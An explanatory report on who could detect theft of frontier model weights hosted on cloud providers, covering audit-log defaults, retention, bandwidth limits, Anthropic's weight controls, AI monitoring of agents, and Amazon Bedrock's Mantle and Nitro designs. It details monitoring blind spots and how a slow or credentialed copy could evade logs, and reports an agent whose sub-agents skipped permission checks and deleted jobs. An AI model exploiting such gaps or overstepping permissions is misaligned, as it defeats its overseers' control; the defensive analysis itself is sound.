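# Who would notice a copy of frontier model weights leaving a cloud provider's machines

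## Who runs and who watches each layer of a hosted model

Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable hardware can run the model without asking the company that made it. The companies behind the most capable models, called frontier models, keep many of their weights on computers owned by cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing power and storage.

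The developer trained the model and owns the weights, and the provider owns or operates the cloud on which it runs. End customers send prompts and receive answers but never hold the weights. The developer and provider each watch part of the system. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so either could easily miss a theft unless it notices the copying itself. Who is in a position to notice depends on where in the system the copying happens.

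### Why the weights lie open in memory

In *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put the largest models at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. One trillion parameters take up about 1 terabyte at 8 bits each and about 2 terabytes at 16 bits. The leading closed developers generally don't disclose the sizes of their current models, so an open model has to serve as a comparison. The model card for *Kimi K3*, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits each. Moonshot put the full weights online in July 2026, and anyone may now download them, modify them and run them locally, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Someone who stole closed weights would technically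 be able to modify and run them in much the same way.

A terabyte is very little data for a data centre. It fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a 10-gigabit network link carries it in about 13 minutes.

Encryption protects the model's weights on a disk or in transit over a network, but it helps much less while the model is running. To answer a prompt, a step known as inference, the processors repeatedly multiply the numbers of the prompt by the weights, which requires the actual values. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for doing arithmetic on encrypted data, would in principle avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed of inference. The system therefore has to decrypt the weights somewhere. They are usually then readable in the memory of the server's main processor, of its accelerators (the specialised chips, mostly GPUs, that do the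 multiplying), or of both, and anyone who can read that memory can copy the model.

### The shared responsibility model

Cloud providers publish a "shared responsibility model" that divides security duties between themselves and their customers. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers everything from the host operating system and virtualization layer down to the physical security of the building. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which covers the operating system on its rented machine and the applications, firewall settings, permissions and data above it. The division depends on the service. On EC2, AWS's virtual machine rental service, the customer patches the operating system. On S3, its storage service, AWS also runs the operating system, and the customer decides about encryption and permissions. The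 customer inherits all physical controls from AWS and can check them using the compliance documents AWS supplies.

Microsoft divides responsibility in much the same way. Whatever the product, the customer is responsible for its data, endpoints (the devices that connect to the cloud), accounts and access management. For its AI services, Microsoft handles the infrastructure and model hosting. Microsoft also has a separate scheme for AI, in which the platform layer's work includes safeguarding the model's weights, its training data and the infrastructure that runs it.

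Google Cloud, too, is always responsible for the network and infrastructure and always leaves access policies and data to the customer, but it openly criticizes this arrangement. Google argues that most cloud breaches come from misconfiguration, and that telling customers which settings are theirs does little to help them choose good ones. Its own variant, "shared fate", adds secure default configurations, tested templates and a route to cyber-insurance through Munich Re and Allianz. This probably reduces careless mistakes, but it helps less after a theft of weights, since an insurance payment doesn't retrieve a copy. Google also concedes that the two sides' duties "aren't easily defined" in incident management, which would include handling a suspected copy of a model.

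These schemes have two columns, provider and customer, where the customer is a company that rents servers or uses AI. A developer that lets a cloud provider sell access to its model fits neither column well. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, tried to fix this in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), which has a separate role for the model's developer and a rule that every component should have exactly one accountable party. The developer's listed duties are secure design and training, testing, documentation and the disclosure of flaws. The platform provider's duties include securing the infrastructure against unauthorised access. Neither list includes watching for copies of the weights while someone else hosts them. The framework mentions model theft in a sample prompt that readers can give an AI assistant to work out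 who owns the risk. CoSAI also noted that, as of May 2026, AWS had not published an AI version of its shared responsibility model.

### Virtual machines, bare metal and provider-run services

The boundary between developer and provider sits in a different place in each of the usual hosting arrangements.

When a developer rents a virtual machine, the provider runs the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server into separate virtual machines, and the developer runs everything inside that machine. Other renters, or tenants, may have machines on the same server. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes a hypervisor with no networking, no general-purpose file system and no way to log in, while separate cards in the server carry all network and storage traffic. According to AWS, there is no mechanism for any person or system to log in to these hosts or read a customer's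 memory, and staff can do maintenance only through a limited set of commands, all logged and audited. As a result, AWS cannot debug rare faults in place and has to reproduce them, at the customer's request, on separate non-production hardware.

The same restriction makes it hard for AWS to recognize a theft in progress. Its cards carry the traffic, so it can measure how much data leaves a machine, but it can't access the memory that would show whether the data was a model. Only the developer can monitor activity inside the machine. AWS suggests in *Isolate data from your own operators* that renters with very sensitive data shut out their own staff too, by removing every interactive way into the machine, making its storage read-only and allowing only authenticated, logged commands. This also gives a developer fewer logs to read, because there are fewer ways in.

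On bare metal, the developer rents the whole physical server without the provider's hypervisor on it. Specialised AI clouds rent out GPU clusters in this form. The developer controls one more layer and no longer has to trust a hypervisor, but it still depends on hardware and firmware that somebody else controls. It sees no more of that hardware and firmware than it would on a virtual machine. In AWS's design, a security chip stops the main processors from rewriting the firmware, a job the hypervisor normally does. The provider can also still start, stop and reset the server through its management controller, a small separate computer on the server board.

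In a provider-run service such as Amazon Bedrock, the developer supplies a model and the provider sells end customers access to it. CoSAI makes the customer responsible for the operating system and for serving and monitoring the model on rented infrastructure. On a managed platform, the provider is responsible for the model catalogue and computing infrastructure, and the customer only chooses and evaluates models. The developer may have no machines of its own involved. It then learns what it would have logged inside a virtual machine only if the provider shares that information.

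### Securing a layer and seeing into it

An audit log is a record of who did what to which resource, and when. Cloud providers log control-plane and data-plane actions separately. The control plane is the set of systems that create, configure and grant access to machines, storage and identities, and the data plane is the set that works on the content itself. AWS calls creating a storage bucket a management event and reading a file from it a data event. The following is a rough summary of the providers' published designs and logging rules for a rented virtual machine.

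| Layer | Who operates it | Who logs it | Who can read the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and staff | Provider | Provider | Provider; the developer gets auditors' reports |
| Hardware and firmware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Hypervisor | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Storage | Provider runs it; developer sets permissions and encryption | Provider's logging service, for reads often only after the developer switches this on | Developer, for the entries it has switched on |
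| Control plane | Provider runs it; developer sends it commands | Provider, by default | Developer for its own commands; provider for most internal ones |
| Developer's workload, with the weights in memory | Developer | Developer, with tools it installs | Developer |
| Accounts | Provider runs the identity system; developer decides who gets access | Provider, by default for changes of permission | Developer |

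The hypervisor row does not apply to bare-metal machines. In a provider-run service, the provider is responsible for the workload row and may also be responsible for the storage and account rows.

The shared responsibility model shows who operates and must secure each layer of a hosted model, but not who can see what happens there. The developer is always responsible for its data, yet it depends on the provider for any record of how the storage system handled that data. The provider is responsible for the hardware and can see the hardware's logs, but it usually doesn't know which of its thousands of disks holds a frontier model. CoSAI warns of blind spots like these in systems where "no one has full-stack oversight".

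The developer mostly gets documents instead of a direct view of the provider's systems. CoSAI recommends that customers ask a cloud provider for a SOC 2 Type II report (an outside auditor's opinion on whether security controls worked over some past period), a summary of penetration tests and agreed times for incident response. These are reasonable evidence that a provider is well run, but they can't establish whether someone copied a particular file on a given day. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that outsiders find it hard to verify a provider's limits on its own staff, though a third party did examine those limits in the case of Nitro.

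A developer can gain some control over a machine it cannot access by using attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software the machine is running. The developer encrypts its weights, and a key service releases the key only to a machine whose statement matches the approved software. The weights are then decrypted only inside a protected area of memory that the host's operating system and hypervisor cannot read. It matters who runs the key service, because its log of released keys lists the machines that were able to decrypt the model.

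NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, written for companies that host somebody else's model in this way, gives the platform operator no access to readable weights and the model's owner no access to the operational logs. NVIDIA says the protection does not hold against flaws in the inference software itself, a compromised administrator of the key service, side channels (leaks through timing and similar traces) or physical attack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that insecure backups can expose the weights, since the protection covers only the computation, and that anyone who controls the control plane can duplicate a service or change its security policy.

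### Four kinds of monitoring gap

A copy of the weights can escape notice because it is unrecorded, unseen, expired or unrecognised.

The *unrecorded* copy leaves no entry in any log, and the likeliest cause is a default setting. AWS, in *Logging data events*, tells customers that it does not log data events by default and charges extra for them. Google Cloud, in its *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, says the same of its Data Access logs, with an exception for its analysis service BigQuery, and explains that such logs can grow very large. Microsoft, in *Activity log in Azure Monitor*, writes that its default log doesn't typically capture reads, and that customers must set up the collection of data-plane logs themselves. For ordinary businesses this is a sensible saving. For weights it is close to the worst possible default, because a theft by copying is a read. Imagine an engineer who downloads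 a weights file from a bucket for which nobody switched on data events. The next morning the bucket looks exactly as it did, and its log is empty. (A provider may keep request logs of its own for billing or repairs, in which case a record exists and the developer simply can't get at it.)

A copy is *unseen* if somebody has a record of it but the party with the most to lose cannot read that record. Developers cannot read logs from the lower layers, by design. AWS's *Passive communications design* describes how the AWS control plane collects the logs of each Nitro host and how alarms about suspicious behaviour go to AWS's operators. A record can also be out of reach within the developer's own company. Google Cloud's ordinary role for viewing logs does not give access to the Data Access logs in their default location, so a developer's security analyst may lack the entries that matter. As an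 invented example, suppose a provider's technician copies a disk to a test machine while tracing a fault. The provider's internal log records the copy, but the developer has no access to that log.

Cloud logs also expire. *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes how AWS customers can view 90 days of management events, one account and one region at a time, unless they arrange for longer storage. Microsoft deletes its default log after 90 days too, but customers can pay to keep entries for up to 12 years. Google Cloud keeps its administrative log for a fixed 400 days and lets customers keep logs with an adjustable period for 1 to 3,650 days, according to *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs*. If a contractor gave an outside account access to the weights in January, and the developer found its model running on a stranger's server in June, the entry naming the contractor would have expired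 in April under the 90-day defaults but would still exist under Google's 400-day period.

The *unrecognised* copy is the hardest to deal with because the right people can read its log entry, but the entry looks routine. Servers copy the weights often in normal operation, since each new one that joins a service has to load them. If forty servers load the file each night and an intruder uses a stolen credential to start a forty-first, the log shows an approved identity reading the usual file at the usual hour. The network address may not help much either. Google Cloud replaces the caller's address with "private" when one of its services calls another inside its production network, and for some calls from virtual machines in other organisations, the log shows only that the caller was internal.

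Neither company notices a copy when each has a gap in what it can see or recognise, and the two gaps can differ. The developer could not see the technician's copy, while the provider's staff could read the log line but did not know what was on the disk. A developer can close some gaps on its own by paying to record reads and keep the entries for years. That would not have revealed the technician's copy, because only the provider held the record and only the developer knew the disk's value.

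## What a developer can see in its own accounts: Anthropic's weight controls

A developer has its clearest view of the accounts and machines it runs itself, where it decides what to log. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes in detail how one company watches them. The protections, known as ASL-3, took effect in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic applied them as a precaution because it had not established whether the model needed them. The security measures are meant to leave the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

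The standard covers hacktivists, criminal gangs, corporate spies, untargeted state hacking, and employees who have no access to the systems that process weights. It does not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or insiders who have access to those systems or can request it. The standard therefore excludes most of the people best placed to copy the weights unnoticed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of a later company document, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, including itself, can yet defend against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states.

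### Controls that leave evidence

Anthropic counts more than 100 new controls. Many only make theft harder, but some also produce a record that someone could use to detect it.

Two-party control probably leaves the clearest record. An employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Every approved access by an employee therefore has a name, a reason, an approver and an end time, and an analyst can treat an employee's read of the weights outside an approved period as suspicious.

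The rule applies to employees, but servers also have to load the weights, and a thief using a server's identity would not have to submit a request. The obvious remedy is to have fewer such identities. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access (permission that doesn't have to be requested each time) to systems holding weights or customer data. Anthropic did not say how many remain.

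Software allow-listing lets only approved programs run on employees' devices. A blocked program is a useful warning that someone has got into a laptop, which usually happens well before anyone reaches the weights. Anthropic claims only that allow-listing and its detection software together stop "less sophisticated malware". Because allow-listing covers employees' devices, it provides no evidence about the cloud servers that hold the weights. It would also do little about an employee who misused an approved program.

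In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed ten notable controls, several of which make a stolen password or token less useful. Only approved devices can log in to systems that contain weights, privileged cloud accounts must reauthenticate every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations even if the credentials are valid. Rejected requests are good evidence of misuse because honest staff should rarely produce them. Cloud logs can help find them, since AWS has a category of log entry for calls made through a renter's private network connection, including denied calls.

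Anthropic also collects security events in one place, where software checks them for anomalies, and it sets up decoys known as honeypots. Decoys are one of the better ways to detect copying that looks like routine traffic. No server has any reason to load a fake weights file, so a single read is enough to raise an alarm. A decoy would not catch a thief who already knew which file was real.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well these controls work. In 2025 Anthropic still listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as future work. The August 2026 Risk Report repeated the ten controls with caveats on six, but according to ai.rud.is, the public version redacts the caveats and doesn't identify which six controls they apply to.

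### The arithmetic of a bandwidth limit

Most of these measures are standard practice at companies that take security seriously. When Anthropic announced them, it singled out a limit on egress bandwidth (the rate at which data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights) as more specific to model weights. Because the weights file is so large, the limit is meant to make it slow to steal.

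The time a copy takes is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. The table also gives times for 2.8 terabytes, the approximate size of Kimi K3. Anthropic describes its own weights only as "multi-terabyte".

| Outbound speed | 1 terabyte | 2.8 terabytes |
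|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 6.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.6 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 26 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 259 days |

A workable limit on outgoing data has to leave room for legitimate traffic. Suppose a cluster sends its users 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, at about 4 bytes each, or 3.2 megabits per second. If the developer sets the limit at twice the normal rate, a thief can use the other 3.2 megabits per second to take a terabyte in about 29 days. If the limit is ten times the normal rate, to allow for busy periods, the same theft takes about three days. The thief could also shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, though this would reduce the model's quality somewhat. If several clusters have separate limits, the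 thief could send data out through all of them at once, so the speed of the theft depends on their combined spare capacity.

Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" in 2025 and gave no figure for them. It expected them to become low enough "over time" that a thief would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before somebody noticed, even after compromising much of the rest of the system. Anthropic also reported that setting the limits helped staff detect and respond to other problems, because they had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why. By August 2026 it had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so that data can leave only by routes somebody has deliberately opened.

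All this assumes that the copy leaves through a network the developer controls, but weights in cloud storage can leave another way. The storage service answers requests over the provider's network, so someone with a working credential might read the file from elsewhere, or copy it into another customer's storage, without using the cluster's outbound connection. Anthropic's rule about network locations is meant to stop people from reading the file from outside. To prevent copying into another customer's storage, Anthropic uses the cloud's policy system to block anyone from writing weights to storage outside its perimeter. The bandwidth limit doesn't help in either case, and the developer has to rely on the provider's enforcement and logs.

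### What the cloud logs for a renter

The three largest providers do not log reads of stored files by default. They differ mainly in how they treat encryption keys and how long they keep log entries.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to settings and permissions | On | On | On |
| Reads of stored files | Off | Off | Off |
| Use of the renter's encryption key | On | Off | Off |
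| Default retention | 90 days for settings changes | 400 days for settings changes, 30 days for most other logs | 90 days for settings changes |

According to AWS's help pages, reads never appear in the free 90-day event history. To record them, the renter has to create a "trail", which delivers log files to a storage bucket, and set it to include the relevant data events. AWS's security guidance *WKLD.07* recommends this for any bucket with sensitive or business-critical data. The extra charge need not be large, because renters can limit logging to particular resources and operations, and a developer has only a few buckets of weights to watch. It is probably trivial compared with the cost of running the model.

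A developer can still switch on too little logging. AWS treats reads of files in a bucket and reads of a disk snapshot (a saved copy of a server's disk) as separate types of data event. If a server keeps the weights on its disk and somebody makes a snapshot, the default log records that the snapshot was created, but logging for the bucket alone would not record who then read the snapshot.

Encryption can provide a second record. If the developer controls the key through the provider's key service, software has to send that service a request to unlock the weights, and the service can log who made the request and when. AWS treats these requests as management events, which it logs by default. Google's default logging is less helpful. *Mastering GCP Security*, a guide from the vendor Binadox, warns that an intruder with stolen credentials could decrypt data with a Google Cloud key without generating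 an administrative alert. Microsoft doesn't log the fetching of a secret from a key vault by default.

If the provider holds the key on its own behalf, the developer generally gets no such log. Even a complete key log records only that someone unlocked the file, not where the contents went. Services may also reuse an unlocked key for a while, so one entry can cover many reads.

Log entries take time to arrive. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* gives an average delay of about five minutes for its audit-log service, with the caveat "This time is not guaranteed." Tracebit, a security vendor, measured the delay and found the figure accurate. Microsoft says entries in its default log are usually available within 3 to 20 minutes. These delays are harmless in most investigations, but at 10 gigabits per second a terabyte can be copied in 13 minutes. With AWS's average delay, the developer would have about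 eight minutes to read the entry, understand it and cut the connection. On Azure, the entry for the permission change that let the thief in might arrive after the copy was complete. A log can help stop a theft in progress only if something else slows the thief, which is a strong argument for the bandwidth limit.

Slowing a theft down can make it outlast the logs, though. Suppose an intruder changes a permission on the first day, copies the weights to a machine inside the cluster, and then sends them out at 1 megabit per second. The transfer of one terabyte finishes on day 93. Under a 90-day default, the entry for the permission change has expired by then. On Google Cloud that entry would last 400 days, but the record of the read would be gone by day 93, even if the developer had switched on logging for reads. Binadox's *Mastering Log Retention in Google Cloud for Security and FinOps* gives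 a default of 30 days for the storage area that holds most other logs. A developer with a strict bandwidth limit should therefore keep its logs for at least as long as the slowest theft the limit allows, and preferably much longer.

A developer cannot alter the default logs, such as AWS's event history and Microsoft's activity log, so an intruder who takes over its account can't erase them. An AWS trail, which the developer sets up itself, writes its files to a bucket the developer manages. An intruder with enough permissions might delete those files unless the developer has locked them. A wrong setting can also make the bucket unreachable, in which case AWS tries to redeliver the files for 30 days.

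### "Eyes on everything"

A large developer with all these logs switched on has far more entries than its staff could read, so Anthropic proposes having AI read them. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic promises an "eyes on everything" state in which it keeps centralised logs of all critical AI-development activities. AI would then search them for security threats, signs that training has departed from the company's published principles, and worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems themselves.

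The goal is still open. Anthropic's roadmap of 19 October 2026 gives a target date of 1 January 2027, the same as in the May version. The company describes such goals as public targets it will grade itself against, rather than hard commitments.

The August 2026 Risk Report gives some idea of how incomplete Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents was. According to a summary by ai.rud.is, one monitor checked every completion of a certain type from common agent software. Another checked 25% of the more consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. About 50 cases a week reached human researchers. Two weeks after the report, Anthropic announced that it had extended this after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents.

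These monitors read what agents write and do, which is different from logging every access to the weights. But an incident in the same report shows how a similar gap could hide a theft. An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing, whereas copying a file would have left nothing missing. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

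Another failure lasted much longer, from May 2025 to April 2026. For the outside workers who rate Claude's answers, a setting switched off both the filters against biological misuse and the log of what the filters would have caught. The case did not involve weights, but it suggests that a company can lose a log for eleven months without noticing. A programme to watch everything would need to check that each expected log is still arriving.

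AI analysis could help most with copies that would otherwise go unrecognised. A model could compare each read of the weights with staff schedules, approved requests and planned server launches, which a human analyst rarely has time to do. It might also produce many false alarms, since servers read weights so often. Reducing the number of legitimate reads could help. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists a candidate security project to pilot a system in which all staff, including researchers, would use models only through an interface and never handle the raw weights. Any direct read by a person would then stand out. The company chose two other projects, a mock secure research environment and a method of checking which weights produced an output.

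In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged "structural coverage gaps" in its monitoring and wrote that its safeguards relied to a significant extent on security by obscurity, meaning they work partly because an attacker doesn't know the details. An employee who helped build the monitoring would know those details.

### Where the evidence stops

Even a complete version of "eyes on everything" would cover only Anthropic's own development activities. On a rented virtual machine, the company cannot see past the hypervisor to the hardware, the building, or the provider's internal storage and control-plane operations.

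Someone who read the weights from below the virtual machine would not need a second Anthropic employee's approval and would not run a program on an Anthropic laptop. The data might never cross the outbound connection whose speed Anthropic limits. Cloud providers keep records of their own staff's activity, and some sell customers a partial view of them, but these records are separate from the ordinary audit logs.

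Anthropic's threat model includes attacks on cloud infrastructure providers, and it requires outside partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including audit logging, protection against insiders and approval for access to model deployments. Critics dispute whether the standard covers the provider's own staff. The requirement should at least mean that partners keep logs, but Anthropic did not say whether it can read those logs or would receive partners' alerts. This matters for a large part of its business. In February 2026, Anthropic listed Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure, alongside its own service, as places where customers could use Claude Opus 4.6.

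What Anthropic can see is also changing. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres and for "platform security", because it is building its own data centres and using more bare-metal machines. In its own buildings it can log who enters and what the management controllers do. On rented bare metal it gains visibility only into the hypervisor's layer. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity.

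## A model served from an account its developer cannot enter: Amazon Bedrock

When Anthropic runs Claude on machines it rents, it can require approval for each employee's access, limit outbound traffic and plant decoy files. It cannot set up these controls itself on Amazon Bedrock, because AWS owns the accounts in which the model runs. AWS lists more than 100 models on Bedrock, from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Moonshot AI. Some of these developers publish their weights, but for a closed model such as Claude, AWS holds a working copy of weights that the developer otherwise guards closely.

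### From the developer to the deployment account

The developer uploads the model to an escrow account. (An AWS account is a container for machines, storage and permissions, with its own logs.) Bedrock can use the model from there, but the escrow account has no permission to access Bedrock's own accounts. AWS then deploys the model in a "model deployment account", with a separate one for each developer. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, developers cannot access these deployment accounts, and traffic to and from the models stays on AWS's network.

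Inference runs on AWS's side, in an account the model's developer cannot enter. *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture*, an unofficial article, says that the base model is stored in S3 in a separate AWS account and that the inference software reads it from there. Poolside, which develops coding models, writes that its models are encrypted at rest in the deployment account.

A single delivery of weights can lead to many copies. Bedrock can send a request to another region for processing, so the weights have to be there already. End customers can also fine-tune some models, which means training them further on their own examples. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock FAQs* explain that Bedrock makes a separate copy of the base model for this and trains the private copy. Customers can then duplicate their fine-tuned models, though they never receive the files. Each of these operations is a legitimate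 reason for AWS's systems to read or duplicate weights, which makes an illegitimate copy harder to recognise.

### A wall built to protect prompts

AWS keeps developers out mainly to protect end customers. A bank that sends confidential documents to Claude through Bedrock may not want Anthropic to read them or train on them. AWS's *Generative AI data protection with Amazon Bedrock* says that contract terms may not be enough to reassure such a customer. A developer that cannot enter the account where its model runs cannot read the prompts there, even if its contract allows it.

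Because the developer cannot enter the account, it also cannot monitor access to its own weights. If someone at AWS reads the stored file, any log entry belongs to AWS's account. The developer cannot turn on data events for a bucket it doesn't own, and it cannot compare the read with a list of planned server launches, because AWS plans the launches.

Protecting prompts doesn't require all of this secrecy. AWS could send the developer a list of which identities read the weights file and when. The list would contain no prompts and would reveal nothing about end customers, except perhaps roughly how busy the service is. AWS's public account of Bedrock's inference system doesn't mention such a list.

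### Mantle: machines without a login

AWS introduced that system, called Mantle, in December 2025. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* defines "zero operator access" as AWS operators having no technical means of reaching customer data. This is stricter than Bedrock's baseline rule, which gives an operator only the access a task needs, for a limited time. AWS logs and audits how that access is used.

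AWS left out the usual tools for remote login, including Secure Shell and serial consoles. Staff administer the machines through automation and restricted commands. The service accepts only software updates with a valid signature, and nobody can alter the machines' configuration in place. For the services that handle weights and run inference, AWS adds attestation through a component called NitroTPM.

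If AWS built Mantle as described, an insider can no longer log in to a server and copy the model out of its memory. The insider would probably have to change the software instead. If an engineer hid a few lines of code in an update to send the weights elsewhere, and the reviewers missed them, the signature would still be valid and the attestation would still match, since both confirm only that the machine is running approved code. The update process should at least leave a record of who wrote and approved the change, but AWS would hold that record.

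AWS presents attestation as proof for any party, so a developer could in principle check it directly. For medical models, AWS has proposed attested environments so that the publisher need not rely on the host's promise not to copy the model. The Mantle announcement describes AWS using attestation for its own service but doesn't say that developers receive the results. Developers therefore still have to rely largely on AWS's word about its internal arrangements.

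AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* explains that customer requests to either of Bedrock's two addresses go to the same engine, Mantle, so all Bedrock models get the zero operator access design.

The exceptions concern prompts. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and that its staff may review whatever the automated classifiers flag. AWS exempts some eligible customers until the end of 2026. For OpenAI's closed models, it keeps only flagged traffic. AWS says it does not share the retained material with the models' developers. Securosis, a security research firm, criticised AWS for introducing data retention without warning and questioned whether customers could trust Anthropic with their data. The change shows that AWS can alter by policy what people may read, even in a system whose machines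 have no login.

### The Nitro design and its outside review

Mantle runs on Nitro, the design that keeps AWS's staff from logging in to rented servers or reading their memory. AWS uses Nitro on ordinary machines and on those with GPUs or Amazon's own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia. On a rented machine, Nitro separates AWS from its customer. In Bedrock, AWS is also the customer, because one part of the company runs the physical servers and another runs the model service on them. Nitro can keep the first group out of the service's memory, but it wasn't designed to keep a tenant out of its own machine, so Mantle has to keep the second group out.

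The best outside evidence about Nitro comes from NCC Group, a British security consultancy that AWS hired in late 2022, according to Redford (2023), in *Public Report*. The full review, by Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, considered seven claims:

- No AWS employee can log in to the underlying server.
- No administrative command can reach customer content on it.
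- Employees cannot read content on the server's own storage or on encrypted disk volumes.
- Employees cannot read encrypted data in transit over the network.
- Every administrative command requires authentication and authorisation.
- AWS always logs access to these commands.
- Servers run only tested and signed software, which no employee can install directly.

The reviewers concluded that the architecture fully supported all seven claims. They relied on interviews with Nitro engineers, internal documents and screen-sharing, and did no hands-on testing. They did not assess the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards and their software, EC2's general control services or physical security. (A separate dispute about Anthropic's security policy arises from the possibility that a provider could physically attack its own servers.) They also would not vouch that AWS had built the system as designed,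 or that it would not later change its policy by choice or under compulsion.

Within those limits the review is valuable, because experienced outsiders with access to the internal documents looked for a way in through the design and found none. AWS has sometimes slightly overstated the result. *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* (Liguori) quotes the qualification that NCC found no gaps "as a matter of design", but the slides in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) say only that the review affirmed all the security claims. The review also predates Mantle by more than two years.

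Some of its details are less reassuring for weights than for ordinary data. The storage claim covers a server's own storage and encrypted disk volumes but does not mention S3, where Bedrock reportedly stores its base models. Redford and Kuan describe a design in which a malicious operator could do about as much harm as a small hardware failure, partly because quotas limit how many systems one person can touch. That target is sensible for a cloud with many customers, since most of them would be unaffected. But a thief needs only one copy of the weights, and the few servers that run a single copy of the model hold all of them.

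### What the formal proof covers

AWS has since gone further with one component that NCC left out. In June 2026 it released the Nitro Isolation Engine on machines with its new Graviton5 processor (InfoQ, 2026). *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes a small program beneath the rest of the hypervisor that controls the tables mapping each virtual machine's memory to the server's physical memory. The rest of the hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and when they run, but to access a virtual machine's memory or processor state, it must send a request for the engine to check.

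AWS used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of the program behaves as specified in every possible state. Testing can cover only some of those states. The proof, which a computer checked line by line, grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to 330,000 at release. (AWS had already applied formal methods to a smaller target, the code that reads incoming network commands on the card controlling each server, according to AWS.)

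Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains how to state "nobody can read this" as mathematics. If two computers have matching public registers but different private ones, an observer who sees only the public registers can't tell the computers apart. If both then run a program that writes a 1 to the public register only when the private one holds a certain value, their public registers may differ. If they do, the observer has learned something about the private values. The confidentiality proof establishes that no step it covers can produce such a difference, except through releases of information that the specification allows. This includes always wiping memory before reusing it, so a new virtual machine can't find weights that an earlier one left behind.

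The proof is much stronger evidence than a design review, but it is about a narrower subject. Saidi notes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that it covers the commands for starting, running and removing a virtual machine, and that it assumes the compiler and hardware are correct. Chong, Dockins and colleagues list PCI device management among the parts still to come. PCI is the standard connection for attaching GPUs and other accelerators to servers. Large models run mainly on accelerators, but the first machines to use the engine are general-purpose ones. For now the proof probably provides little evidence about the weights of a large model on Bedrock.

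AWS plans to extend the proof and to let third parties inspect the code. Even a complete proof would cover only the boundary around a virtual machine. The inference software inside has to read the weights, and the proof would not show whether that software also sends them somewhere.

### Whether weights are "customer data"

AWS's promises mostly concern "customer data" or "customer content", which may not include a developer's weights. The Mantle announcement gives prompts and completions (the model's answers) as examples of customer data. The customer there is the company calling the model, and the developer is a "model provider", one of the parties the design keeps out. The weights also sit in an account that belongs to AWS rather than to any customer, so on a narrow reading the promises don't cover them.

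Other statements are broader. One of Amazon's principles for its AI infrastructure is that the operator must be unable to access customer content and AI data, and Amazon gives model weights as an example. Wilson likewise says that inference must not expose inputs or model weights to operators. Mantle uses attestation for the services that handle weights, which suggests that AWS's engineers had weights in mind too.

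The wording probably makes little difference on a running machine, which holds prompts and weights together, because staff without a login can reach neither. It matters more for the stored weight file, which exists before any prompt arrives and which automated systems have to read whenever AWS adds capacity. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the confidentiality of user data and of the model as separate aspects of a secure inference system, and a provider could protect one well and the other badly.

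The wording could also matter in a legal dispute. According to Wilson, AWS has written its limits on operator access into its service terms. But AWS classes certain Bedrock models as "Third-Party Content" sold by outside companies. The developer of such a model is therefore a seller, and its rights over the weights probably depend mostly on its private contract with AWS.

### Who has the logs and the keys

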